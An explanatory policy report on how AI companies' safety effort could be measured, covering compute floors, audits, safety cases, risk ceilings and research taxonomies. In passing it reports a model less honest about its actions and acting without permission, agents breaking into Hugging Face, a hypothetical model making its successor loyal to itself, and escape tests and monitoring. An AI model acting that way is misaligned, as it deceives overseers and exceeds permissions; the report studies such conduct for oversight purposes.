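The last option is to run the test on the 5 percent of compute set aside for unpublished work. The test wouldn't count towards the safety floor, and it would compete with capabilities research. If it needed 1 percent of the company's compute, it would use a fifth of that 5 percent. The company would have a strong reason to drop the test, and if it went ahead, its reported safety share would leave out one of its more useful safety projects.

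Monitoring raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. The group notes that some safety work needs compute while models are running, for example to improve monitoring. But records from monitoring a company's own research agents are full of its code. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute costs, and a strict publication rule would exclude the part spent on monitoring internal work. The group's one example of an exception, model architecture, protects a commercial secret, but the exceptions would also have to cover results that are dangerous in themselves, such as a reliable way to make a model help design a pathogen.

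### The audited alternative

The group's second choice, which it calls competitive with the first, drops publication. Companies would meet an internal safety floor. Third-party auditors would check that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by building any capabilities insights from that research into its frontier models. The government would then adjust the floor according to those gains.

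This version suits the sabotage test, because the researchers could use the real system without showing it to rivals. It works poorly for the coding example, because the company would keep the whole $100 million. The auditors would have to detect such cases, which publication only discourages, by estimating an insight's value before the company had used it. Engineers often can't predict which of their ideas will improve the next model, so the estimates would probably be rough.

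It is also unclear whether the safety floor should rise or fall. If auditors found that a fifth of the safety compute was advancing capabilities, a regulator could raise the floor to make up the difference. To have 25 percent left after removing that fifth, the company would have to spend 31.25 percent of its compute on safety. With 70 percent reserved for customers, the total would exceed 100 percent, so the customer floor would have to fall. A regulator who cared mostly about slowing capabilities might lower the safety floor instead. Gan's results support raising it, as long as customers lose no more than the regulator intended.

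### What critics said

The group believes the US government could already require pacing with almost no preparation. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project post replied that no federal statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, so the government would have to stretch an emergency law. The Defense Production Act, for example, exists to increase factory output, not to limit what data centres do. The reader estimated that a new law and its rules would take four to six years, while the group's own median forecasts for AI that fully automates coding fall between 2027 and 2030. Another reader pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. A crisis might produce a law quickly, but writing workable exceptions for secret code would still take time.

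Other readers criticized the reliance on auditors. The group's example of deep access is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, working inside Anthropic. One commenter objected that such access is voluntary, so a company can narrow it as soon as an audit threatens its training plans. Another contrasted it with banking, where the law gives examiners a right of entry. A third cited Felix Choussat's argument that auditors with access to the whole company could do nearly everything the group wants. If so, the audited floor is the better option and publication adds little. But thezvi reports that embedded evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access that companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Auditors would face the same resistance over the code they had to read before allowing an exception.

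Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, want any policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies. They don't apply this test to the publication rule, which may fail it. A company that already used a quarter of its compute for unpublished safety research would have to publish that research or fund another quarter, and the second option would break the customer floor. A company that had done no safety research would have no unpublished findings to give up.

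The group hoped to have a more "battle-tested" proposal within a few months, but Gan was still describing the August version in November. Amodei's essay that month offers five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. They do not include a safety floor, although he argues that other companies can adopt safety methods once someone publishes them.

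### What someone must still count

Publishing safety work replaces a hard question about each project with easier ones about the company, which still need answers. One is what counts toward its total compute. A company that left out a fifth of its compute, perhaps because a partner owned the chips, could report a 25 percent safety share while using only 20 percent of its compute for safety. Another is what counts toward the customer floor. A company could have an outside firm use its models to generate training data and then buy the data back, so that capabilities work counted as customer use. To prevent this, the group would make companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, and it would have auditors check that the outside use was real.

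Someone must also judge the quality of the published work. A company could meet the floor by running one standard safety test on its models thousands of times and publishing every score. The work would be public and useless to rivals, but it would hardly advance safety. To rule it out, the government would need to decide what counts as safety progress. The group also recommends measuring the company's overall capabilities, but that wouldn't settle the question. Another commenter wanted part of the safety compute reserved for studying whether AI systems can suffer. Such work would count automatically under a plain publication rule, as would nearly anything else a company was willing to publish, but under the audited floor someone would first have to define safety research.

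The resulting figure would be the share of a company's compute spent on published work under the floor. It wouldn't be comparable to Anthropic's 6 percent, which includes unpublished research and follows a different rule for dual-use work. By publishing research it already does, a company could double the first figure without changing the second.

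## The view that companies should report risk controls, not effort

Some people argue that companies should report their risk controls instead of their safety effort, because a company can double its published safety share without doing any new work or becoming safer. A risk control is a measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as cutting a training cluster off from the internet or having one AI system monitor another. On this view, a company should report which controls it has, how well they did in tests and how much risk remains, and nobody needs to know how many people or chips that took.

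### The case against counting effort

Effort can stay the same while risk rises. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had regressed on alignment tests. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it was less honest with users about what it had done than GPT-6 Astra, released less than a month earlier, and it tended to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's safety effort is unlikely to have changed much in those few weeks, so a staff count would not have revealed the problem that the tests found.

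A company's measured safety effort may also fall because its team has become more efficient. Suppose OpenAI's engineers cut the overhead of its new monitoring from 20 percent to 5 percent and still caught the same misbehaviour. For every 100 units of monitored work, safety compute would fall from 20 units to 5, lowering the company's safety share without making anyone less safe. Under a required minimum safety share, the company might have to find another 15 units of work to count as safety or keep the less efficient monitoring.

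If a law set a target share, every company would also have a reason to relabel existing work as safety work. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. Nothing suggests these moves were cosmetic. But a monitor is itself a model that has to run cheaply, so an engineer who makes models run faster could join a monitoring team and do much the same work as before.

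The last objection is that safety work is spread across teams. Anthropic raised this in reply to the Glass.ai count, and OpenAI's documents describe a similar arrangement. OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit listed a preparedness team that forecasts dangerous capabilities, research teams for safety and alignment, and platform safety teams that write usage policies and act against misuse. A Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company evaluates risks and safeguards. Later that year a spokesperson said that OpenAI had distributed its preparedness work across multiple teams, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Someone counting only the preparedness team would have recorded a cut even if the same people were still doing the work. But a reorganisation like this can also hide a real cut.

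### Safety cases and risk reports

The most developed alternative is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases come from industries where failures kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal to use them for advanced AI. A developer might claim that it can train a model on hacking exercises without endangering anyone outside the company. It would split this into smaller claims: the model can't reach the internet, a monitor would notice if it did, and staff would stop the run in time. Each claim needs evidence, such as the results of having other models try to escape, and a reviewer can challenge any step in the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system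 is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context", so a case for training a model would not cover selling it.

OpenAI adopted the idea on 28 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because AI systems change in unexpected ways with each gain in capability, which makes it harder to argue that they are safe than to argue that aircraft are.

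*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. After a safety case is written, another member of staff looks for holes in it and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Auditors get enough access to check the safety case, and the leaders of a run answer for it in their performance reviews.

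These rules concern evidence and authority, not resources. The closest to a spending rule in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* is advice to invest heavily in sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models train, but no amount is given. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. thezvi doubted that the September plan would be enough but thought that full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of present practice.

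Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks, has relied on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models together with the safeguards against it. Amodei argues that publishing such detailed risk analyses improves society's oversight of AI companies. A roadmap is closer to a statement of effort, but readers would still need to know how many people were working on the plan to judge whether it was realistic.

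OpenAI and Anthropic both want the law to follow the same approach. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asks on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national regulation that is "capability-based". OpenAI's leaders later proposed that a company show it has adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set level of capability, but they left open who would enforce this (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). A draft bill from Anthropic would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

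Companies may prefer this approach partly because it lets them keep their budgets private. But a regulator who can block a model could cost a company far more than publishing the percentage of its budget spent on safety would.

### A compute floor or a ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project prefers a risk limit to its compute floors. Under the limit, the government would appoint outside assessors with employee-level access to each company. Each assessor would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe, and the government would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company. Each company's average would have to stay under a ceiling, for example 1 percent a month.

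The group derives the 1 percent from the worked example that supplied Gan's 75 and 40 percent. In that example, three companies share a total risk of about 40 percent over 18 months, or just under 1 percent per company per month. The group admits that this is enormously high. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1 percent a month is roughly 14,000 times that hourly limit.

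A monthly ceiling also limits how fast risk builds up, but not the total. If the slowdown stretched the timetable from 18 months to 30, three companies that stayed exactly at the ceiling would incur a total risk of about 60 percent. The regulator would have to lower the ceiling as the timetable lengthened, or the risk from the added months would cancel the benefit of slowing down.

The group still expects a good risk ceiling to beat a compute floor. Holding capabilities research to a constant share of compute gains time mostly while models are still fairly weak. The group thinks extra time is worth more later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help with safety research. A ceiling also gives companies a reason to take specific precautions. Suppose a company catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself. The company could keep using the model and still comply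 with a compute floor, but under a ceiling the assessors would raise their risk estimates and the company would probably have to withdraw it. Companies might also agree to use algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer, because the switch would lower every company's assessed risk.

The drawbacks mostly concern the assessors, who must be competent and able to resist pressure from the companies. A hostile government could also use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. Compute floors are cruder, but they apply equally to everyone, and a regulator who ignored a violation would be easier to catch.

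The group also admits that a ceiling "may not adequately incentivize long-run safety research". A company close to its limit this month will pay for better monitoring, which lowers the estimate at once, but it gets little credit for a project that might explain in two years why models deceive people. Gan's case for early safety spending shows why this could matter, because a monthly ceiling would give a company no reason to spend until the danger was close. A regulator could combine a ceiling with a small floor for long-run research, but it would then face the problem of defining that research again.

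### The reply: controls are hard to report too

People who want effort figures can accept much of this criticism and reply that risk is harder to measure than effort. Suppose a government appoints three assessors, who put a company's monthly risk at 0.2, 1 and 5 percent. The average is about 2.1 percent, so the company exceeds a 1 percent ceiling. Without the most worried assessor, the average would be 0.6 percent and the company would pass. Using the same assessors for every company makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show which assessor is right. The AI Futures Project points out that METR's existing outside assessment of AI companies gives no numerical risk estimates.

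Capability thresholds have a similar problem. OpenAI would base its thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare across companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A standard for reporting controls would need agreed definitions as much as one for reporting effort would. OpenAI seems to accept this, as it calls for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

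An honest report on controls can also be wrong. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models on 1 October after adding safeguards. Three weeks later, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system, as Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. This supports outside testing of controls rather than counting staff, but it weakens the idea that companies can simply report outcomes.

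The case for reporting effort is strongest for risks that nobody yet knows how to control. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out an argument that a highly capable AI system would be honest because its developers had trained it to win debates. The argument rests on four claims, including that success at debating implies honesty and that the system won't become much less honest once in use. The paper ends with a list of open problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument became compelling. A company working on those problems has no finished control to report and may not have one for years. Nobody can tell how close its researchers are to a solution, but the company can report how many people it has working on the problems.

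Companies could start reporting research effort now. Anthropic's compute disclosure shows that a developer can classify a week of its own research by purpose, though nobody outside the company has checked the result. A reliable measure of catastrophic risk could take much longer to develop.

### What company frameworks say about staff and money

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for managing severe risks, and laws in the European Union and California now refer to these documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them and finds nine common elements:

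- capability thresholds
- security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- safeguards on the use of models
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- testing that draws out a model's full abilities
- the timing of tests
- accountability
- updates to the policy

All twelve policies cover safeguards on use, and eight set conditions for halting development. Staff, budgets and compute for safety research are not among the nine elements, although a company could mention them under accountability.

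*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent. The scores measure what companies commit to in writing, which may differ from what they do.

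The findings most closely related to resources are about roles. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Even a full score would show only that someone holds the job, and a risk officer with two assistants would score the same as one with two hundred.

In their frameworks, companies often promise effort without saying how much. They tend to commit to "developing" safeguards instead of specifying them in advance, and for loss of control over AI they typically describe open research directions. A promise to develop a safeguard is hard to judge without knowing whether anyone is working on it. Every company also scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. The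 frameworks therefore also contain little information about the remaining risk, which makes them a poor substitute for effort figures.

Some of these policies have since changed. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite introduced the Risk Reports but dropped its earlier promise to pause development whenever its safeguards fell short. OpenAI now has a separate framework that covers risk assessment and mitigation and is meant to meet its legal duties.

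### What effort figures add to a report on controls

Suppose two companies publish equally good safety cases for their current models, but one has 20 people working on problems that the next generation of models will raise and the other has 200. A regulator can ignore this difference when deciding whether to allow today's training run. The difference would be very useful for judging which company is likely to have a good safety case in two years, though not conclusive, because the 20 might be better researchers.

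Staffing can also show that a control is about to weaken. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing and expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Keeping one person on call at all hours takes more than four full-time employees. If the number of AI agents tripled and the on-call team stayed the same size, the written control would not change, but people would have less time for each alert. The number of alerts per reviewer would show the strain before an incident did, while the overall share of resources the company devotes to safety probably wouldn't.

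Even a detailed effort figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people would nearly double its safety staff if Glass.ai's figure of 119 were right, but would be a much smaller increase if the company already had 500.

The objections to counting effort are strongest for controls that already work. If two monitors catch the same attacks, the cheaper one is better, so cost is a poor measure of safety. The objections are much weaker for research on unsolved problems, where there is no finished control to test. A company could report its effort on controls and on research separately. If it then cut the cost of monitoring from 20 percent to 5 percent, only the figure for controls would fall, and readers could see that the company hadn't cut its research.

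## Existing lists of safety research categories

A company that reports its research separately from its controls, or divides the research further, needs categories that other companies also use. Researchers, think tanks and funders have already drawn up several lists of categories to set priorities, see what companies had published or invite grant applications. Although none of the lists was made for adding up staff or compute, they have enough in common that a reporting standard could build on them.

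### Lists of research priorities

The list with the widest backing is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). An eight-member committee drafted it, and more than 100 people from 11 countries commented on it around a conference in Singapore that April. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several government institutes. The aim was to identify shared priorities and help scientists and policymakers talk to each other. The list leaves out policy research and sorts technical research into three areas:

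- risk assessment, which measures how likely and how severe a harm is
- development, which covers specifying how a system should behave, building it and checking that it works as specified
- control, which covers monitoring a system after deployment and intervening when something goes wrong

The committee sorted research topics rather than actual projects, and its areas overlap. For example, building an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons counts as development if the filter is considered part of the system, but as control if the system is only the language model. Two companies with identical filters could therefore report them under different headings.

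A second conference led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, which added societal resilience as a fourth area. Ecosystem monitoring, such as watermarking AI-generated images and tracing the source of a harmful model, moved from control to the new area. A company that switched from the earlier edition to this one could therefore report a fall in control research even if its researchers' work had not changed.

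The 2026 contributors hope to inform research funding and to show where research needs more transparency and reporting. They also rearranged the same research under seven policy headings, including cyber misuse, child safety and loss of control. Research can't be totalled across these headings because most of it appears under more than one. Ecosystem monitoring appears under six, and work on the safety of openly released models under four.

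The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has a much finer list. Its *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divides technical research into 20 categories and 105 sub-areas. The categories include robustness, fairness, multi-agent interactions and cybersecurity for AI models. The starting point was a 2024 review by Anwar and colleagues of safety problems in large language models, and about 15 experts helped revise the list. Fifty-three experts then rated the sub-areas they knew, to help funders decide where $10 million would do most to prevent severe harm.

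One of the 20 categories shows why a list of priorities can work poorly as a standard for reporting research effort. "Understanding in-context learning, reasoning, and scaling behavior" includes research on which training conditions and data help models learn to reason. It also includes forecasting new abilities, the sub-area that the experts ranked highest. That ranking makes sense for a funder, because predicting a dangerous ability helps people prepare for it. But a company trying to build a better reasoning model could truthfully report much of its capabilities research under this category.

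### Lists of published work

IAPS had earlier tried to find out what companies were working on. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers on developing AI safely that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They wanted to help funders avoid duplicating the companies' work, and they sorted the papers into 11 categories:

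| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 |
| Model organisms (simple models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

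The three researchers sorted the papers themselves from titles and abstracts, and checked the results with a language model. They put each paper only in the category that fit it best, so the category counts add up to 80, which would not be possible with the seven Singapore policy headings. They also published the spreadsheet, so anyone can re-sort the papers.

Counting papers underrepresents research that companies keep secret. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies may withhold robustness research because it could help attackers, while interpretability research is relatively safe to publish. The 19 papers on interpretability and 10 on robustness may therefore be a poor measure of how many people worked on each.

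*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, an annual survey that helps researchers navigate the field, covers many more organisations. Its sections include white-box safety (methods that look inside a model), black-box safety (methods that work on a model's behaviour from outside) and "Evals" (tests). Its editors sorted about 800 links, using a language model for the first pass, and spent about two hours on each entry. The entries on practical interpretability work and safeguards against misuse also estimate how many full-time staff work on each approach, which is close to what a company would report.

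The review also shows the limits of sorting so much material quickly. A commenter from one of the listed groups wrote under *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* that a language model seemed to have invented three titles credited to the group, although the links were correct. The section on tests includes five papers that measure progress towards human-level general ability, which a stricter reader might call capabilities research.

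### Funders' lists

A funder's list shows what it wants to pay for this year. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) came from a large foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, which expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. Its staff and technical advisers chose 21 research areas, and applicants then picked the area that suited their project. The foundation grouped the areas into five clusters:

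- adversarial machine learning, in which one team tries to break another's safety measures
- sophisticated misbehaviour, such as a model pretending to be aligned during training
- model transparency
- trust from first principles, meaning theories that would predict how a model behaves
- alternative approaches

The foundation says the clusters have "overlap and ambiguity" and that its choice of areas leans towards those its evaluators know. It was most concerned about AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, so it left out much other safety work. It had separate calls for governance research and for tests of what models can do.

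The Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is narrower still. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, it funds work on two questions, which are how to stop AI systems that attempt actions threatening collective security, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. UK AISI says the first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* deliberately concentrates on areas that the organisers think the field underrates, and *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* refers applicants to Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research for further ideas. Research may therefore be missing from a list like this because it already has enough money.

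### Six kinds of work in four lists

The table shows where six kinds of work fall in four of these lists. Some placements are judgement calls, because the lists don't always name the work directly.

| Work | Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Delaney and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Development | Mechanistic interpretability | Interpretability, explainability, and transparency | Model transparency |
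| Training models on human preferences | Development | Enhancing human feedback | Scalable oversight and alignment techniques | No place, though research on models that trick their human raters fits sophisticated misbehaviour |
| Filters against misuse | **Two places:** development or control | Robustness, or out of scope if added after release | Robustness | No clear place; adversarial machine learning is closest |
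| Tests for dangerous biological knowledge | Risk assessment | Safety evaluations | Domain-specific AI evaluation design | No place; separate call for capability tests |
| Protecting model weights from theft | **Two places,** briefly in each: risk assessment and control | No place | Cybersecurity for AI models | No place |
| Research on bias | No heading | No place | Fairness | No place |

Suppose a company has 100 people doing this work: 15 on interpretability, 25 on training with human preferences, 20 on filters, 10 on biological tests, 20 on protecting weights and 10 on bias. O'Brien and colleagues' categories would count all 100, and the Singapore list would count 90. Delaney and colleagues' categories would count 70, or 50 if the filters were added after release. Only the 15 interpretability researchers clearly fit Open Philanthropy's call. The foundation never offered its call as a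 definition of safety research, so the 15 shows how narrow a funder's list can be. Even the two IAPS lists, published less than a year apart, differ by at least 30 people.

Interpretability appears in all four lists and in the *Shallow Review*. Work on making models withstand attack also appears in every list, though under different names. Tests for dangerous biological knowledge appear in every list except that of Open Philanthropy, which had a separate call for such tests. This agreement counts for less because the Singapore committee and both IAPS teams drew on the same review, by Anwar and colleagues.

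Lists can also use the same category name for different work. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and researchers study whether that text accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. The Singapore committee put this work under interpretability, while Delaney and colleagues put it under honest AI. Open Philanthropy put a related area, hidden messages in written reasoning, under sophisticated misbehaviour. If two companies each reported their interpretability staff, one might count the people who study written reasoning and the other might not.

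The lists differ on bias and weight protection mainly because their makers were worried about different harms. Delaney and colleagues considered only large-scale misuse and accidents, which leaves out most research on bias. They treated model theft as part of technical governance, a separate field. Protecting weights is also often routine engineering, which wouldn't count as research under the Frascati Manual, the international guide to R&D statistics. Bengio and colleagues include bias among the nine areas they want funded, but Bengio also sat on the committee whose Singapore list has no heading for it.

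The lists also differ, less obviously, in how they classify training on human preferences. Delaney and colleagues' largest category includes both the standard method, which already makes chatbots more useful, and debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. Debate is mostly not ready for use. The Singapore list puts human feedback under development and debate under control. Someone who considers the standard method product work and debate safety research can't get the right total for safety research from either list's headings.

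Nobody is responsible for reconciling these lists. When a postdoctoral researcher posted *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* on a forum, a commenter replied that their own group had done something similar the year before and suggested checking how well the two matched.

### Reporting narrow categories separately

A standard could avoid choosing one boundary for safety research by having each company report narrow categories with no official total. Readers could then add up the categories they would include and see where they disagree. The IAPS mapping already allows this for papers. Interpretability accounts for 19 of its 80 papers, or 24 percent. A reader who thinks human feedback is mostly product work can remove that category's 31 papers, which leaves 49 and raises interpretability's share to 39 percent.

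This works only if the categories are narrow where people disagree, and reporting quickly becomes harder and less accurate as categories are added. The 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted at Anthropic would average about one person per sub-area if spread over 105 sub-areas, and many people would have to divide their week between several. Even a small error would then change a sub-area's figure by a large percentage. O'Brien and colleagues had a similar problem with their ratings. Their top-ranked sub-area rests on three ratings of its importance and four of its tractability, and they had to exclude sub-areas with two or fewer.

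Reporting categories that contain only a few people would also reveal confidential information. A rival that saw a company move eight people into multi-agent safety research might guess that the company was developing a product that uses many agents. Knowing how few people guard the model weights would help someone trying to steal them. If a category contained only one person, colleagues could tell who it was, and perhaps what they were working on.

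Merging the company's smallest categories would hide some of the most useful information. If Delaney and colleagues had combined every category with fewer than five papers, seven of their 11 categories would have become a single "other" line with 11 papers, or 14 percent of the total. That line would have included model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, the three categories they thought companies were least likely to take up without outside funding or effort.

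About a dozen categories would probably be enough if they were divided where the existing lists disagree. Training on human preferences would need a separate line from debate and similar methods, and misuse filters, weight protection and bias would each need their own. Interpretability could stay on one line if the standard specified whether it included research on written reasoning. With a dozen lines, Anthropic would have about ten people per line by Glass.ai's count, few enough that the breakdown would still reveal something, but much less than one with 105 lines.

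A company would also need a rule for work that fits two lines. The simplest is Delaney and colleagues' rule of putting each piece of work on the one line it fits best, which keeps anyone from being counted twice in the total. A filter would then go on the filters line whether the company thought of it as development or control. The rule wouldn't settle how much of a mixed project to count as safety effort. If the categories changed, as the Singapore areas did between 2025 and 2026, companies would also need to recalculate the earlier year on the new list to make the two years comparable.

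## How R&D statistics and sustainability reporting set their standards

National statisticians routinely recalculate old figures under new categories, and they have argued for more than 60 years about what counts as research. Aid agencies, climate regulators and accountants have had similar arguments about green spending, emissions and R&D costs. These standards show which rules people can apply consistently and how having a target to meet can affect the figures people report.

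### The Frascati Manual

Governments measure R&D using the Frascati Manual, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. National experts agreed on the first version in Frascati, Italy, in June 1963. The United States had already surveyed companies' R&D for about a decade, but governments needed common definitions to compare countries. The seventh edition is the *Frascati Manual 2015* (OECD, 2015).

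R&D in this sense is creative, systematic work that aims to add to knowledge or find new uses for it. An activity has to pass five tests:

- it aims at new findings
- it rests on original ideas that aren't obvious
- its outcome is uncertain
- someone has planned and budgeted for it
- other people could reproduce the results or use them

R&D statistics exclude routine work, such as a routine autopsy or the debugging of existing software. They include a special investigation of deaths to find the side effects of a cancer treatment, and the creation of a more efficient algorithm with new techniques. A company's findings must be new to its industry, so copying a competitor's product doesn't count, however difficult it is. A failed project can count, because a negative result still adds to knowledge.

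The manual has two main ways of counting work that is only partly research. The first goes by the work's primary purpose. A pilot plant counts as R&D while its operators run it mainly to gain experience and data, even if they sell what it makes, and stops counting when it becomes a normal production unit. The second counts only the extra cost. If a new kind of icebreaker, built for regular use with mostly existing technology, costs $300 million and an ordinary one would cost $260 million, only the $40 million due to its experimental nature is R&D. Either method could be tried on dual-use AI projects.

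Where neither method gives a clear answer, the experts agreed on a convention. The first three phases of a clinical trial count as R&D, and the fourth, which comes after approval, counts only if it brings a further scientific or technological advance.

The manual also classifies R&D by its expected use. Basic research is done without a particular application in view, applied research has a practical aim, and experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve a product. Governments also sort their R&D budgets by objective, such as health, energy or defence.

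For staff, the OECD recommends full-time equivalents. A statistician takes the number of people working full time on R&D and adds everyone else's R&D hours divided by the standard hours in a working year:

FTE = full-time R&D staff + (other people's R&D hours ÷ standard hours per year)

A laboratory with ten full-time researchers and 20 engineers who each spend 300 hours a year on R&D has a headcount of 30. If a working year is 1,500 hours, it has 10 + (20 × 300) ÷ 1,500 = 14 full-time equivalents (FTEs). Both counts exclude people who spend less than a tenth of a working year on R&D, because including them could greatly exaggerate the headcount. But if 200 engineers each spent 5 percent of their time on R&D, this cut-off would leave out 10 FTEs of work.

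National statistics offices apply these rules through surveys of companies, universities and public laboratories. The OECD recommends asking about staff and spending on the same form, so that statisticians can compare the wage bill with the FTEs and check that the FTEs don't exceed the headcount.

The OECD's Frascati Manual has never been binding. Countries adopted it partly because they answer R&D surveys from the OECD, the EU and UNESCO, and partly because governments wanted to know how they ranked. Rankings led to targets, such as the EU's 2002 goal of spending 3 percent of GDP on R&D. Many countries' laws now refer to the manual's definition of R&D. Since a 2008 revision of the international rules for national accounts, R&D has also counted as investment, so changing the definition can change a country's measured GDP. The OECD writes that requests to clarify the rules often reflect "conflicting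 agendas and vested interests". The 2015 revision of the manual kept the core definition almost unchanged, to protect the laws and long data series that depend on it.

R&D figures have sometimes been unreliable even with an agreed definition. In 2022 the UK's Office for National Statistics found that its survey had missed much of the R&D in small firms, and it raised its estimate of business R&D in 2020 from about £27 billion to about £43 billion without changing the definition. Companies also have a reason to misreport when a tax cut depends on the figure. In China, companies paid a lower rate of corporate tax if their R&D exceeded a set share of sales. Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu and their co-authors estimated from tax records in 2021 that other expenses relabelled as R&D made up roughly a quarter of what companies reported. A required minimum for safety research would give AI developers a similar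 reason to relabel other work as safety research.

### Rio markers for development aid

Donor governments classify spending more simply. When they report an aid project to the OECD, they use the Rio markers to score how far it aims at each of several environmental goals. The markers are named after the conventions on climate, biodiversity and desertification that came out of the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro.

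The statistics working party of the OECD's Development Assistance Committee, the main forum of donor countries, designed the Rio markers, which use a three-value scale. According to the OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), the working party approved a general environment marker in 1997 and first tried the Rio markers in surveys from 1999 to 2000. It added them to the regular data collection for a three-year trial in 2004 and made them permanent in 2008, 11 years after approving the environment marker.

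A project scores 2, or "principal", if the donor would not have funded it without the environmental goal. It scores 1, or "significant", if it has another main aim but the donor designed or adjusted it to help with the goal. It scores 0 if someone checked and found that it didn't target the goal, while a blank means nobody has checked.

The score depends on the aim stated in the project documents, whatever the project's effects. A programme that prepares clinics for diseases spread by a warming climate can be marked for climate adaptation, but the same programme can't be marked if its documents never mention climate change. This makes projects quick to score, but it also rewards donors for putting the right words in their documents. The OECD tries to limit this by ruling out a score of 1 for obeying local environmental law, making a vague declaration of intent or putting a green roof on a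 school. It also checks titles and descriptions, partly by automated means, and asks donors to revise scores that the descriptions don't support.

Committee members must score the official aid they report, while scoring is voluntary for other donors. This has made the markers standard among governments, though the multilateral development banks use their own method, according to the OECD.
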